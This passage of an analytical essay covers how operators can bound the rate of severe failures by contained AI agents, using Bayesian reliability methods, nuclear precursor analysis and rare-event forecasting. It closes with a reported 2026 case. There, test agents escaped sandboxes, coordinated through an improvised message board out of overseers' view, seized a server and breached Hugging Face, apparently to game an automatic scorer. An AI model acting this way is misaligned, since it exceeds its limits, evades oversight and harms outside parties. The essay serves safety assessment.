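This is eleven times the rate the assessor was 99% confident about, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining 1% doubt. The formula is symmetric in $x$ and $y$, so the claimed rate can't be smaller than the assessor's doubt. An assessor who believes the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident of that to use 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure.

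Clean sessions help quickly at first, because a single one rules out an agent that always fails. The worst prior then moves the 1% to some lower rate $z$. After $n$ clean sessions, the rate $y$ has the weight $A=(1-x)(1-y)^n$ and the rate $z$ has the weight $B=x(1-z)^n$. The probability of failure in the next session is the weighted average of the two rates,

$$\frac{Ay+Bz}{A+B},$$

and the assessor looks for the $z$ that makes this as large as possible. In the example, the worst case falls from 1.1% to 0.14% after ten clean sessions and to 0.104% after 100.

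After that the estimate levels off. Even 10,000 clean sessions can't bring it below 0.1%, because the worst prior puts 99% of its initial probability at exactly 0.1% and none below. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative, since a real expert would take a very long clean record as a sign of a very low failure rate. The expert could add a belief about some lower rate, but people are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

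### Could the system have no fault at all?

An assessor can also get past this floor by giving some probability to the system having no relevant fault at all, in which case it never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 and then sees 1,000 trials without a failure. If the expert gives no probability to the system being free of faults, the worst case stays at about 1 in 2,000. It falls to about 1 in 5,300 if the expert gives that a 50% probability, and to about 1 in 31,000 at 90%.

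Fault-freeness matters even more for long-run predictions. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, assume that a system has no fault with probability $P$ and, if it has one, fails at an unknown rate. Let $s$ be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. The probability of a second clean period of the same length is then

$$\frac{P+(1-P)s^2}{P+(1-P)s}.$$

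The chance of a second clean period is lowest at an intermediate $s$, because a fault with $s$ close to 1 is nearly harmless and the clean record has almost ruled out a fault with $s$ close to 0. For $P=0.5$, the minimum is 83%, at $s\approx0.41$. For $P=0.9$, it is 97%. Under the flat prior, the chance was 50%.

If the operator starts with a 50% belief that the system has no fault, the 10,000 clean sessions give at least a 75% chance that the next 20,000 will pass without a severe failure, and at least a 52% chance that the next million will. Under the flat prior, the chance for a million was about 1%. But almost all of the 52% comes from the operator's initial belief, because a system with a 50% chance of having no fault has at least a 50% chance of never failing.

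This is another reason to expand in steps, since the record adds more to a short prediction than to a long one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a scheme for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Each stage of deployment relies on a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead, and failure-free driving in that period supports the next prediction.

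The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Moving a prior's probability of failure towards certain failure makes the prior more pessimistic before testing, but Strigini and Povyakalo note that it can make the conclusion more optimistic afterwards, because a few clean trials are enough to rule out certain failure. A prior that is cautious about the next session may not be cautious about the next million sessions, so the assessor has to search for the worst prior again for each claim.

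### How much more testing does caution require?

Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution, which also covers records that contain failures, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and gives each range a probability. The worst prior always puts each range's probability on a single point, and the paper shows how to find those points for any required number of future successes.

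They then calculated how many more trials are needed when the rest of the prior is left open. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 trials without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rates, but assumes nothing about how probability is distributed within each range, needs between 39,294 and 46,861 trials for the same claim, depending on where the ranges end. One failure raises the total under the uniform prior to 9,229 and the conservative total to between 52,320 and 62,567. As the assessor specifies more ranges, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

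For a record without failures, assuming the uniform prior's shape within the ranges cuts the required testing by about nine-tenths. This reduction can be legitimate, but the assessor should be able to defend the assumed shape.

When an assessor states beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes surround it, because those beliefs don't rule out a system that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad defend this result against the complaint that it is too harsh, arguing that the zero shows the assessor's evidence is too weak to support the claim. To avoid a zero, the assessor needs grounds for thinking that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

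In earlier work that the 2025 paper builds on, Littlewood and Wright found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero after the fix, as an operator might prefer.

### When a long clean record becomes suspicious

All of these calculations treat sessions as independent. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability $\lambda$ that a session fails given that the previous one failed. If $\lambda$ equals the overall failure probability $p$, the sessions are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger than $p$, successes and failures come in clusters. When $\lambda=1$, the first outcome repeats forever, so the chance of $n$ clean sessions is $1-p$ however large $n$ is, and ten thousand clean sessions provide no more evidence than one.

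In one analysis, assessors give a 5% probability to trial outcomes being clustered rather than independent. Their worst-case confidence in a low failure rate at first rises with each clean trial, almost as fast as it would under independence, but later peaks and falls towards zero. Clustering can represent tests that are too easy or checks that miss failures. In both cases, the record stays clean even if the system is bad.

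A simpler example shows why confidence falls. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the log is sound and that the agent fails severely once in a million sessions, and assigns the other 5% to the possibility that the log misses every severe failure. After 10,000 clean sessions, the probability that the log misses them is still about 5%. It rises to 13% after a million clean sessions and 89% after five million, because a sound log should have recorded about five severe failures by then.

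In their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao find that some prior belief that the system is fault-free prevents the collapse in confidence, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. Confidence instead levels off, and their formula puts the limit at about 93% for an assessor who is 70% sure the system is fault-free and assigns a 5% probability to clustering. More clean sessions can't raise that limit, because the record would look the same if the system were perfect or if the test were one it could not fail. The assessor would have to check the test itself, for example by planting failures to see whether the log records them.

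The follow-up also finds that a record with a few isolated failures can sometimes support more confidence than one with none. Isolated failures are evidence against clustering, and they show that the system can fail in these conditions and that someone notices when it does.

Missing detail in a log can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without recording their kind, even an assessor who tries to use the counts cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An agent operator has the same problem if the log doesn't separate harmless actions that a filter blocked from harmful ones that it let through.

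### Do priors smuggle in confidence?

Critics of the Bayesian approach say it lets an assessor start with unjustified confidence, and some of the best support for this criticism comes from people who use the method. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineering has a long history of strong claims for particular development methods, most with little evidence. AI agents are newer still, and an operator who wants to expand benefits from a favourable prior.

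Defenders of Bayesian inference reply that people make these judgements anyway, and that a prior makes them explicit. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original target for its main software protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review concluded that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim, and regulators accepted that figure on qualitative evidence. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was safe enough to treat as true, but nobody had put a number on that confidence. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, it needed to be 99.91% if there were no test results to add. Extensive testing after the licensing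 did support 1 in 1,000.

The defenders also argue that a prior is a proper way to include design evidence. Safety standards often accept careful development as a sign that software will rarely fail, but Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for turning a list of precautions into a particular failure rate. Careful development is more directly relevant to whether the software has any faults, so it can support a prior probability that the software is fault-free, which the operating record then updates. This is still a theory about certification, and in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing it experimentally.

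The critics are right that a short record can't correct a bad prior. But an operator who leaves out the prior still has to decide whether to expand, and that decision depends on how likely a severe failure is. A reasonable compromise is to publish the estimates from before and after the record is taken into account. If an operator assumed a 50% chance of a million clean sessions and now claims 52%, readers can see that the claim comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

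For an AI agent, the strength of that starting belief should depend on the layer. Engineers can inspect a sandbox with no network connection and might defend a substantial probability that it has no way out. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning to carry out a complex task, and the same is true of a language model deciding whether to stay within its bounds. An operator who relies on the agent's own restraint therefore has little basis for assuming it is fault-free, and needs enough exposure for a bad agent to have failed.

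## Do contained incidents show that containment works?

The operator's log of 10,000 sessions contains no severe failures, but it does contain 20 incidents that were stopped in time. The operator may cite these as evidence that containment works, and a critic may cite them as evidence that the agent left its bounds 20 times. Both are right, because a contained incident shows that something tested a barrier and that the barrier held.

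After a contained incident, people tend to notice only that the barrier held. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses as successes and feel safer after them. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work in which Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate the danger and take more risks after seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. These researchers count an event as a near miss only if chance averted the disaster. "Contained incident" is a broader term because it also covers cases where a safeguard worked as intended, such as a sandbox blocking an upload.

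It isn't always clear whether luck or good design stopped an incident. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, using researchers' terms, calls a near miss "resilient" when people credit good prevention and "vulnerable" when they credit dumb luck. It treats these mainly as two ways of seeing the same event. During AISI's test, an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code, which could be seen either way. An operator can make the judgement less arbitrary by asking if the safeguard or person that stopped the incident was there for that purpose and will be there next time.

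### What one contained incident changes

A contained incident raises the estimated incident rate and lowers the estimate of $q$, the chance that containment fails once an incident has begun. The severe-failure rate is the product of the two, so the effect on its estimate depends on what the assessor believed before the incident.

Suppose an assessor's gamma prior for the incident rate is equivalent to having observed one incident in 1,000 sessions, and the prior for $q$ is uniform. The agent then completes another 100 sessions.

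| What happens in the 100 sessions | Incidents per 1,000 sessions | $q$ | Expected severe failures per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they start | 1.00 | 50% | 500 |
| No incident | 0.91 | 50% | 455 |
| One contained incident | 1.82 | 33% | 606 |
| One severe failure | 1.82 | 67% | 1,212 |

The contained incident improves the assessor's opinion of the barriers, but the expected number of severe failures still goes up. A second assessor might also start with an estimate of one incident per 1,000 sessions, but base it on ten incidents in 10,000 sessions. The same contained incident would barely change this assessor's estimate of the incident rate, and the expected number of severe failures would fall from 500 to 363.

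If the prior for the incident rate carries the weight of $a$ incidents and the prior for $q$ the weight of $c$ incidents, one contained incident multiplies the expected severe-failure rate by

$$\frac{a+1}{a}\times\frac{c}{c+1},$$

leaving aside the small effect of the extra sessions. This is greater than 1 whenever $c>a$. A contained incident is therefore bad news on balance for an assessor who knew more about the barriers than about how often the agent would test them. It is good news for one who expected incidents and had doubts about the barriers.

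### Twenty out of twenty

The operator has 20 contained incidents out of 20. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a run of 20 successes has a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^{20}=0.05,\qquad q\le 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%.$$

After 20 successes out of 20, containment could still fail in up to 14% of incidents. Multiplying this by the observed incident rate, 20 in 10,000 sessions, gives an upper bound of 2.8 severe failures in 10,000 sessions. Counting severe failures directly gave a bound of 3.0 in 10,000.

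The two results are close because the number of incidents cancels out. With $K$ contained incidents in $n$ sessions, the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{K}\times\frac{K}{n}=\frac{3}{n}.$$

An agent with 200 contained incidents in 10,000 sessions would get nearly the same bound as one with 20. The slightly lower figure of 2.8 in 10,000 isn't a real improvement, because it depends on treating the incident rate as known exactly. Using the upper bound on that rate, 29 in 10,000, raises the figure to 4.0 in 10,000.

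Splitting the severe-failure rate into two factors therefore helps only when at least one of them can be estimated from data outside the log. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) makes this split for underwater vehicles. Missions supply plenty of data on how often a vehicle enters an unsafe state, so ordinary Bayesian updating with a range of priors is good enough for estimating that rate. There is almost no data on how often an unsafe state turns into a catastrophe, so the paper uses conservative Bayesian inference for that factor.

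### Testing the barriers on purpose

An operator can get more data on $q$ by staging incidents instead of waiting for them. For example, engineers can instruct the agent to send a marked but harmless file to a forbidden address and see whether the barriers stop it.

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 representative tests of this kind and the barriers pass all of them. Together with the 20 real incidents, that makes 1,020 successes out of 1,020, and the upper bound on $q$ falls from 14% to 0.29%. At the observed incident rate, the bound on the severe-failure rate becomes

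$$0.0029\times0.002\approx 6\text{ in a million}.$$

For a million sessions, this means up to about six severe failures instead of 300. If the operator also uses the upper bound on the incident rate, the figure rises to 8.5 in a million, with at least 90% confidence in both bounds together. The operator would need about 510,000 sessions without a severe failure to establish an upper bound of 6 in a million from ordinary use alone. The tests are much faster because they skip the 499 out of 500 ordinary sessions in which nothing challenges the barriers.

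If one of the 1,000 tests failed, the bound would rise to about 9 in a million. That is still far below 300 in a million, and the operator would have found a flaw to repair.

All of this assumes that the tests are representative, meaning that a real incident is on average no more likely than a test to get past the barriers. The tests have to cover the kinds of incident that occur in real use, in roughly the same proportions. The barriers must have their normal settings, and the people who respond to alarms must have their normal workload and no advance notice. The agent shouldn't be able to tell that it is in a test, or it may behave better than usual. A thousand repetitions of one script are also much weaker evidence than 1,000 varied tests, because a barrier that stops the script once will probably stop it every time.

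Leaving even a minority of incidents out of the tests can undo most of the gain. Suppose that in two of the operator's 20 incidents the agent persuaded an outsider to act for it, and the tests include nothing similar. The only evidence about incidents of this kind is that containment succeeded both times, so the upper bound on $q$ for them is 78%. They occur in 2 of every 10,000 sessions, so they alone could cause up to 1.6 severe failures per 10,000 sessions, about 26 times the bound that complete tests would have given.

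A kind of incident that has never occurred is an even bigger problem, because it could still occur in up to 3 in 10,000 sessions and get past containment every time. The operator is then back to the original bound. To claim 6 in a million, the operator needs a good argument that the tests also cover kinds of incident that are not yet in the log.

Kumar and colleagues intend their registry of published cases partly as a way to check what agent-security tests cover. An operator could list the mechanisms in the registry and see which ones the tests leave out.

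Red teams, groups that deliberately look for vulnerable points, choose the most promising attacks, so their success rate may be much higher than the rate at which real incidents get through. Their results help engineers find weaknesses but are not an estimate of $q$.

### How close did it come?

The calculation so far treats all 20 incidents as equal, although some probably came much closer to a severe failure than others. Nuclear regulators have long measured this closeness. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors, which are milder events that share part of the causal path to a severe failure. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience. The NRC responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor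 Program Summary Description* (2024).

One precursor on the programme's list happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, when a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

The programme's analysts work with *event trees*. A tree starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Every path ends either in a safe state or in damage to the reactor core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its branches, each of which depends on what happened earlier on the path. Adding up the paths that end in damage gives the conditional core damage probability:

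$$P(\text{damage}\mid\text{event})=\sum_{\text{damaging paths}}\;\prod_i P(\text{branch}_i\mid\text{earlier branches}).$$

To score a real event, analysts set the probability of the initiating event to 1. They mark equipment that failed or was out of service as failed, but keep the usual failure probability for equipment that worked, because a generator that started this time might not start next time. The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

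The programme also scores periods when equipment was broken but not needed, by calculating how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An agent operator who discovers that a monitor was switched off for a week could score that week the same way, even if no incident appears in the log.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. Storm debris clogged a filter in one generator's cooling-water supply, but operators bypassed it and the generator kept running. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* records that the emergency systems remained functional and that the NRC found no violations.

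The storm counts as one success out of one if judged only by its outcome. But the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) put the conditional core damage probability at $8\times10^{-4}$, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The most likely path to damage accounted for about 35% of that probability. On that path, both generators and both high-pressure systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and the operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. None of this happened, but the plant had only two such generators and couldn't draw power from a neighbouring reactor.

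The score depends heavily on the model. Leaving the plant's extra backup equipment, such as portable pumps and generators, out of the model raises the probability about tenfold. If people were five times as likely to make mistakes using that equipment, the probability would more than double. The NRC publishes these variations with the result, so readers can see which assumptions matter most.

A small number of events can account for most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, including one at Duane Arnold, made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Regulators would have learned little about the risk from the number of precursors alone.

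The same method can rank an agent's incidents. Suppose customer data can leak only if three barriers fail: a network filter that fails 1 time in 50, a monitor that fails to stop the session 1 time in 10, and a reviewer who wrongly releases an outgoing file 1 time in 5. If the filter stops an attempt, its score is

$$\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{5}=\frac{1}{2{,}500}.$$

If the filter fails and the monitor stops the attempt, the score is $\frac{1}{10}\times\frac15$, or 1 in 50. The log would list both attempts as contained, but the second came 50 times closer to a leak. If the filter stopped 19 of the operator's 20 incidents and the monitor stopped the other, that one incident would account for 72% of the total score.

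The total counts the filter's weakness twice, once in the 1 in 50 used for each ordinary score and again in the incident where the filter failed, so it isn't the expected number of leaks. The individual scores are still useful for deciding which incident to investigate first.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying $\frac{1}{50}$, $\frac{1}{10}$ and $\frac15$ is correct only if each figure is the chance that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones have already failed. Operators who measure each barrier separately don't have those figures. In Butler and Finelli's example of two programs with a shared weakness, the true rate of joint failure could be 1,000 times the product of the programs' separate failure rates.

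Nuclear engineers call the failure of several components from one cause a *common-cause failure*, and they measure it with alpha factors. In a group of $m$ similar components, let $n_k$ be the number of failure events that disabled exactly $k$ of them. The alpha factor is then the share of all failure events that disabled $k$ components:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}n_j}.$$

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate that about 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps in a pair that has to start on demand. The share is 3.47% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures. The NRC used 12.6% for the strainers at Duane Arnold.

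These shares look small, but they have a large effect. The table assumes that each component in a pair fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Share of failure events that disable both components | Times both fail per million demands |
|---|---|
| None, so both fail only by coincidence | 1 |
| 1.07% | 22 |
| 3.47% | 68 |
| 12.6% | 224 |

Improving the individual components also helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. With a shared-failure rate of 1.07%, making each component fail a tenth as often reduces joint failures only about tenfold, compared with 100-fold if failures were independent.

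The storm that cut the power at Duane Arnold also sent debris into both cooling-water lines. One strainer clogged, and the pressure difference across the other reached 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15. As the NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) explains, the cooling-water system ran on electricity from the generators it cooled, so losing either could have meant losing both.

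Using different kinds of equipment doesn't always help. The Kewaunee plant had backup pumps driven by electric motors and one driven by a steam turbine, so a fault in the motors would not have stopped the turbine. But in 1975, resin beads in the water supply clogged the strainers on all the pumps. The NRC gives that event a core damage probability of 3%.

An agent's barriers can share weaknesses too. The same hidden instructions may mislead both the agent and a monitor built on the same language model, and one stolen administrator password might be enough to open the sandbox and switch off the log. A network filter and a monitor may both miss an encrypted upload because neither can read it. Measuring each barrier's failure rate separately would not show the operator that they can fail together.

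Testing all the barriers together avoids this problem, but it requires more tests. The 0.29% bound from the deliberate tests comes from counting how often the whole system failed, not from multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates, so it holds whether or not the barriers fail independently.

Estimating alpha factors for agents would take a lot of failure data. Even the nuclear industry is running short of such data, because its common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make estimation harder. They also found large differences between types of component, with prior estimates for strainers two to three times the general ones. An operator who applied a figure for pumps to language-model monitors would have little reason to trust the result.

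### From mild incidents to severe ones

An operator might also argue that the 20 incidents were not just contained but mild, so a severe one must be very unlikely. Whether that follows depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. Suppose the severity line is a loss of \$100,000, and one incident in ten costs more than \$10,000. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an incident crosses the line is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if they follow a Pareto distribution, with

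$$P(\text{loss}>x)=\frac{1{,}000}{x}\quad\text{for losses above \$1,000},$$

the chance is one in 100. The Pareto distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses remain fairly likely. Even so, 20 incidents would all stay below the line 82% of the time. The absence of a large loss therefore doesn't tell the operator which distribution applies. The average of past losses is no guide either, because this particular Pareto distribution has an infinite mean.

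Severe failures may also have different causes from mild ones. Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents through a chain of causes that includes system factors, such as training and design choices, and contextual factors, such as the inputs an agent receives. A mild incident is evidence about a severe failure only to the extent that their causes overlap. If all 20 incidents came from an agent misreading one ambiguous permission setting, rewriting the setting might bring the count to zero, but a malicious file would be just as likely to take control of the agent and cause a severe failure.

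Extrapolation is better supported when it concerns more of the same behaviour and researchers can measure how close each trial came to producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures that had not appeared in a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once might later get a dangerous one. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This probability measures how close the query came to producing the behaviour, whereas a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred.

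The method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. It turns each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and uses a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ the relationship is close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac1n=a\psi_n+b.$$

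Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The line predicts about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably have found nothing.

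To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give specific harmful information in response to each query. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to predict 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

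A second experiment is closer to the problem of containment. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that the question sets were small and artificial, and that a model's choices in them may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

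The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the later queries always came from the same source as the test queries. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when it fails. Each forecast also relies on only the ten highest scores, which makes it sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. If the test includes nothing from the most dangerous part of the distribution, the line fitted to those scores may have the wrong slope.

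Measuring small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute when it requires many answers to each query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by searching a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for the conditions under which a rare behaviour occurs. The resulting estimates could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

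An operator could adapt the approach by running each of the 1,000 barrier tests many times. A test that the barriers passed once might fail in 1 run out of 500, and the distribution of failure rates across tests would give some idea of how the barriers might perform over a larger set of incidents. At 100 runs per test, this would take 100,000 runs, but the operator could stop early on tests that show no sign of trouble, since the forecast uses only the ten tests with the highest failure rates. The forecast would still apply only to incidents like those in the tests.

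## What did the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the two months before, people at OpenAI had seen agents exceed their limits several times, without severe consequences.

Most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI's technical report, published that August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released an independent analysis on the same day. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis provides no check on how OpenAI handled the warnings in the previous two months.

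### From a failed attempt to a breach

The agents worked in sandboxes meant to control their internet access, but many could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It couldn't open them, so it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI mentions no alert at the time. An observer could have concluded that the agent's own restraint had failed and that the network barrier had held once. With no containment failures in one incident, the 95% upper bound on $q$, the chance that containment fails once an incident has begun, is 95%.

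On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Agents in other runs found such notes and began to answer them, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. These observations were enough to infer that a barrier had failed and that separate runs were influencing one another, but not to predict an attack on another company. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next.

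On 27 June a security monitor flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They saw the agents using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. They may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test, but that would explain only attacks on the test's targets, not attacks on the server that was supposed to contain the agents. They also didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of that server the day before.

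The agents then used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken it over. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By then it was clear that containment could fail. Anyone who checked when the unauthorised account was created would also have seen that the takeover had gone unnoticed for about nine days. It was discovered because the server broke, so a takeover that broke nothing might have lasted longer. The fixes OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July concern credentials and server requests, not monitoring, so there was little reason to expect the next takeover to be noticed sooner.

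There was also little evidence that the repair had worked. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Even if every attempt had the same chance of getting through, three failures in three attempts would leave an upper bound of 63% on that chance. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

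Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

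OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. The alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the tests within six hours and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Investigators reconstructed much of this sequence afterwards. They traced the first file that agents wrote to the server back to 20 April, and the first sharing of break-out techniques on the message board to 26 June. People within OpenAI also knew different things at the same time. Responders had seen the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of its existence or significance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

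### Did the breach cross the severity line?

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. OpenAI reports no impact on its customers' data. Whether this was a severe failure or a contained incident depends on where the severity line lay beforehand, and several reasonable lines give different answers:

| Severity line | First crossed |
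|---|---|
| An agent uses a stranger's credentials | 13 May |
| An agent reaches the internet through a route meant to be closed | 26 May |
| An agent gains administrator control of an internal server | 26 June |
| An agent exploits an outside party's application to run commands inside it | 9 July |
| An agent takes data from Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July |
| An incident risks over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage | Not crossed |

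According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident when it reaches the last line. By that standard, OpenAI still had no severe failures on record at the end of July and no legal duty to tell anyone what had happened. If gaining administrator control counts as a severe failure, OpenAI already had one on record when tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI is now developing a framework that sets out in advance which model behaviours require escalation. These include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which had occurred by the end of May.

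### Why stopping an attempt did not close the path

The network barrier stopped one attempt on 8 May, but within 18 days agents had got through the same server. In July, responders blocked the flaw they had found, and agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. A patch makes the same method less likely to work again, but it is weak evidence about methods nobody has tried yet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes but couldn't possibly patch everything a creative AI could do.

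The agents also still had reasons to try. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. The combination may have been rare, but each part of it had appeared before the incident. The agent on 8 May worked for a long time on an impossible task, and the first message followed four days later.

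OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that by the time of the attack the agents could already produce an answer to any task. They said the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the agents' main motive for the attack.

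Earlier escapes also made later ones easier. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In some cases training had rewarded agents for getting results by out-of-bounds methods, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind this model. On 19 July, agents running on another model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

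A bound such as 63% assumes that each attempt has the same chance of getting through. That assumption failed here because the agents were learning and could build on one another's work. So $q$ was probably rising between May and July, and a count of earlier successes would have made containment look better than it was.

### Past survival as a safety margin

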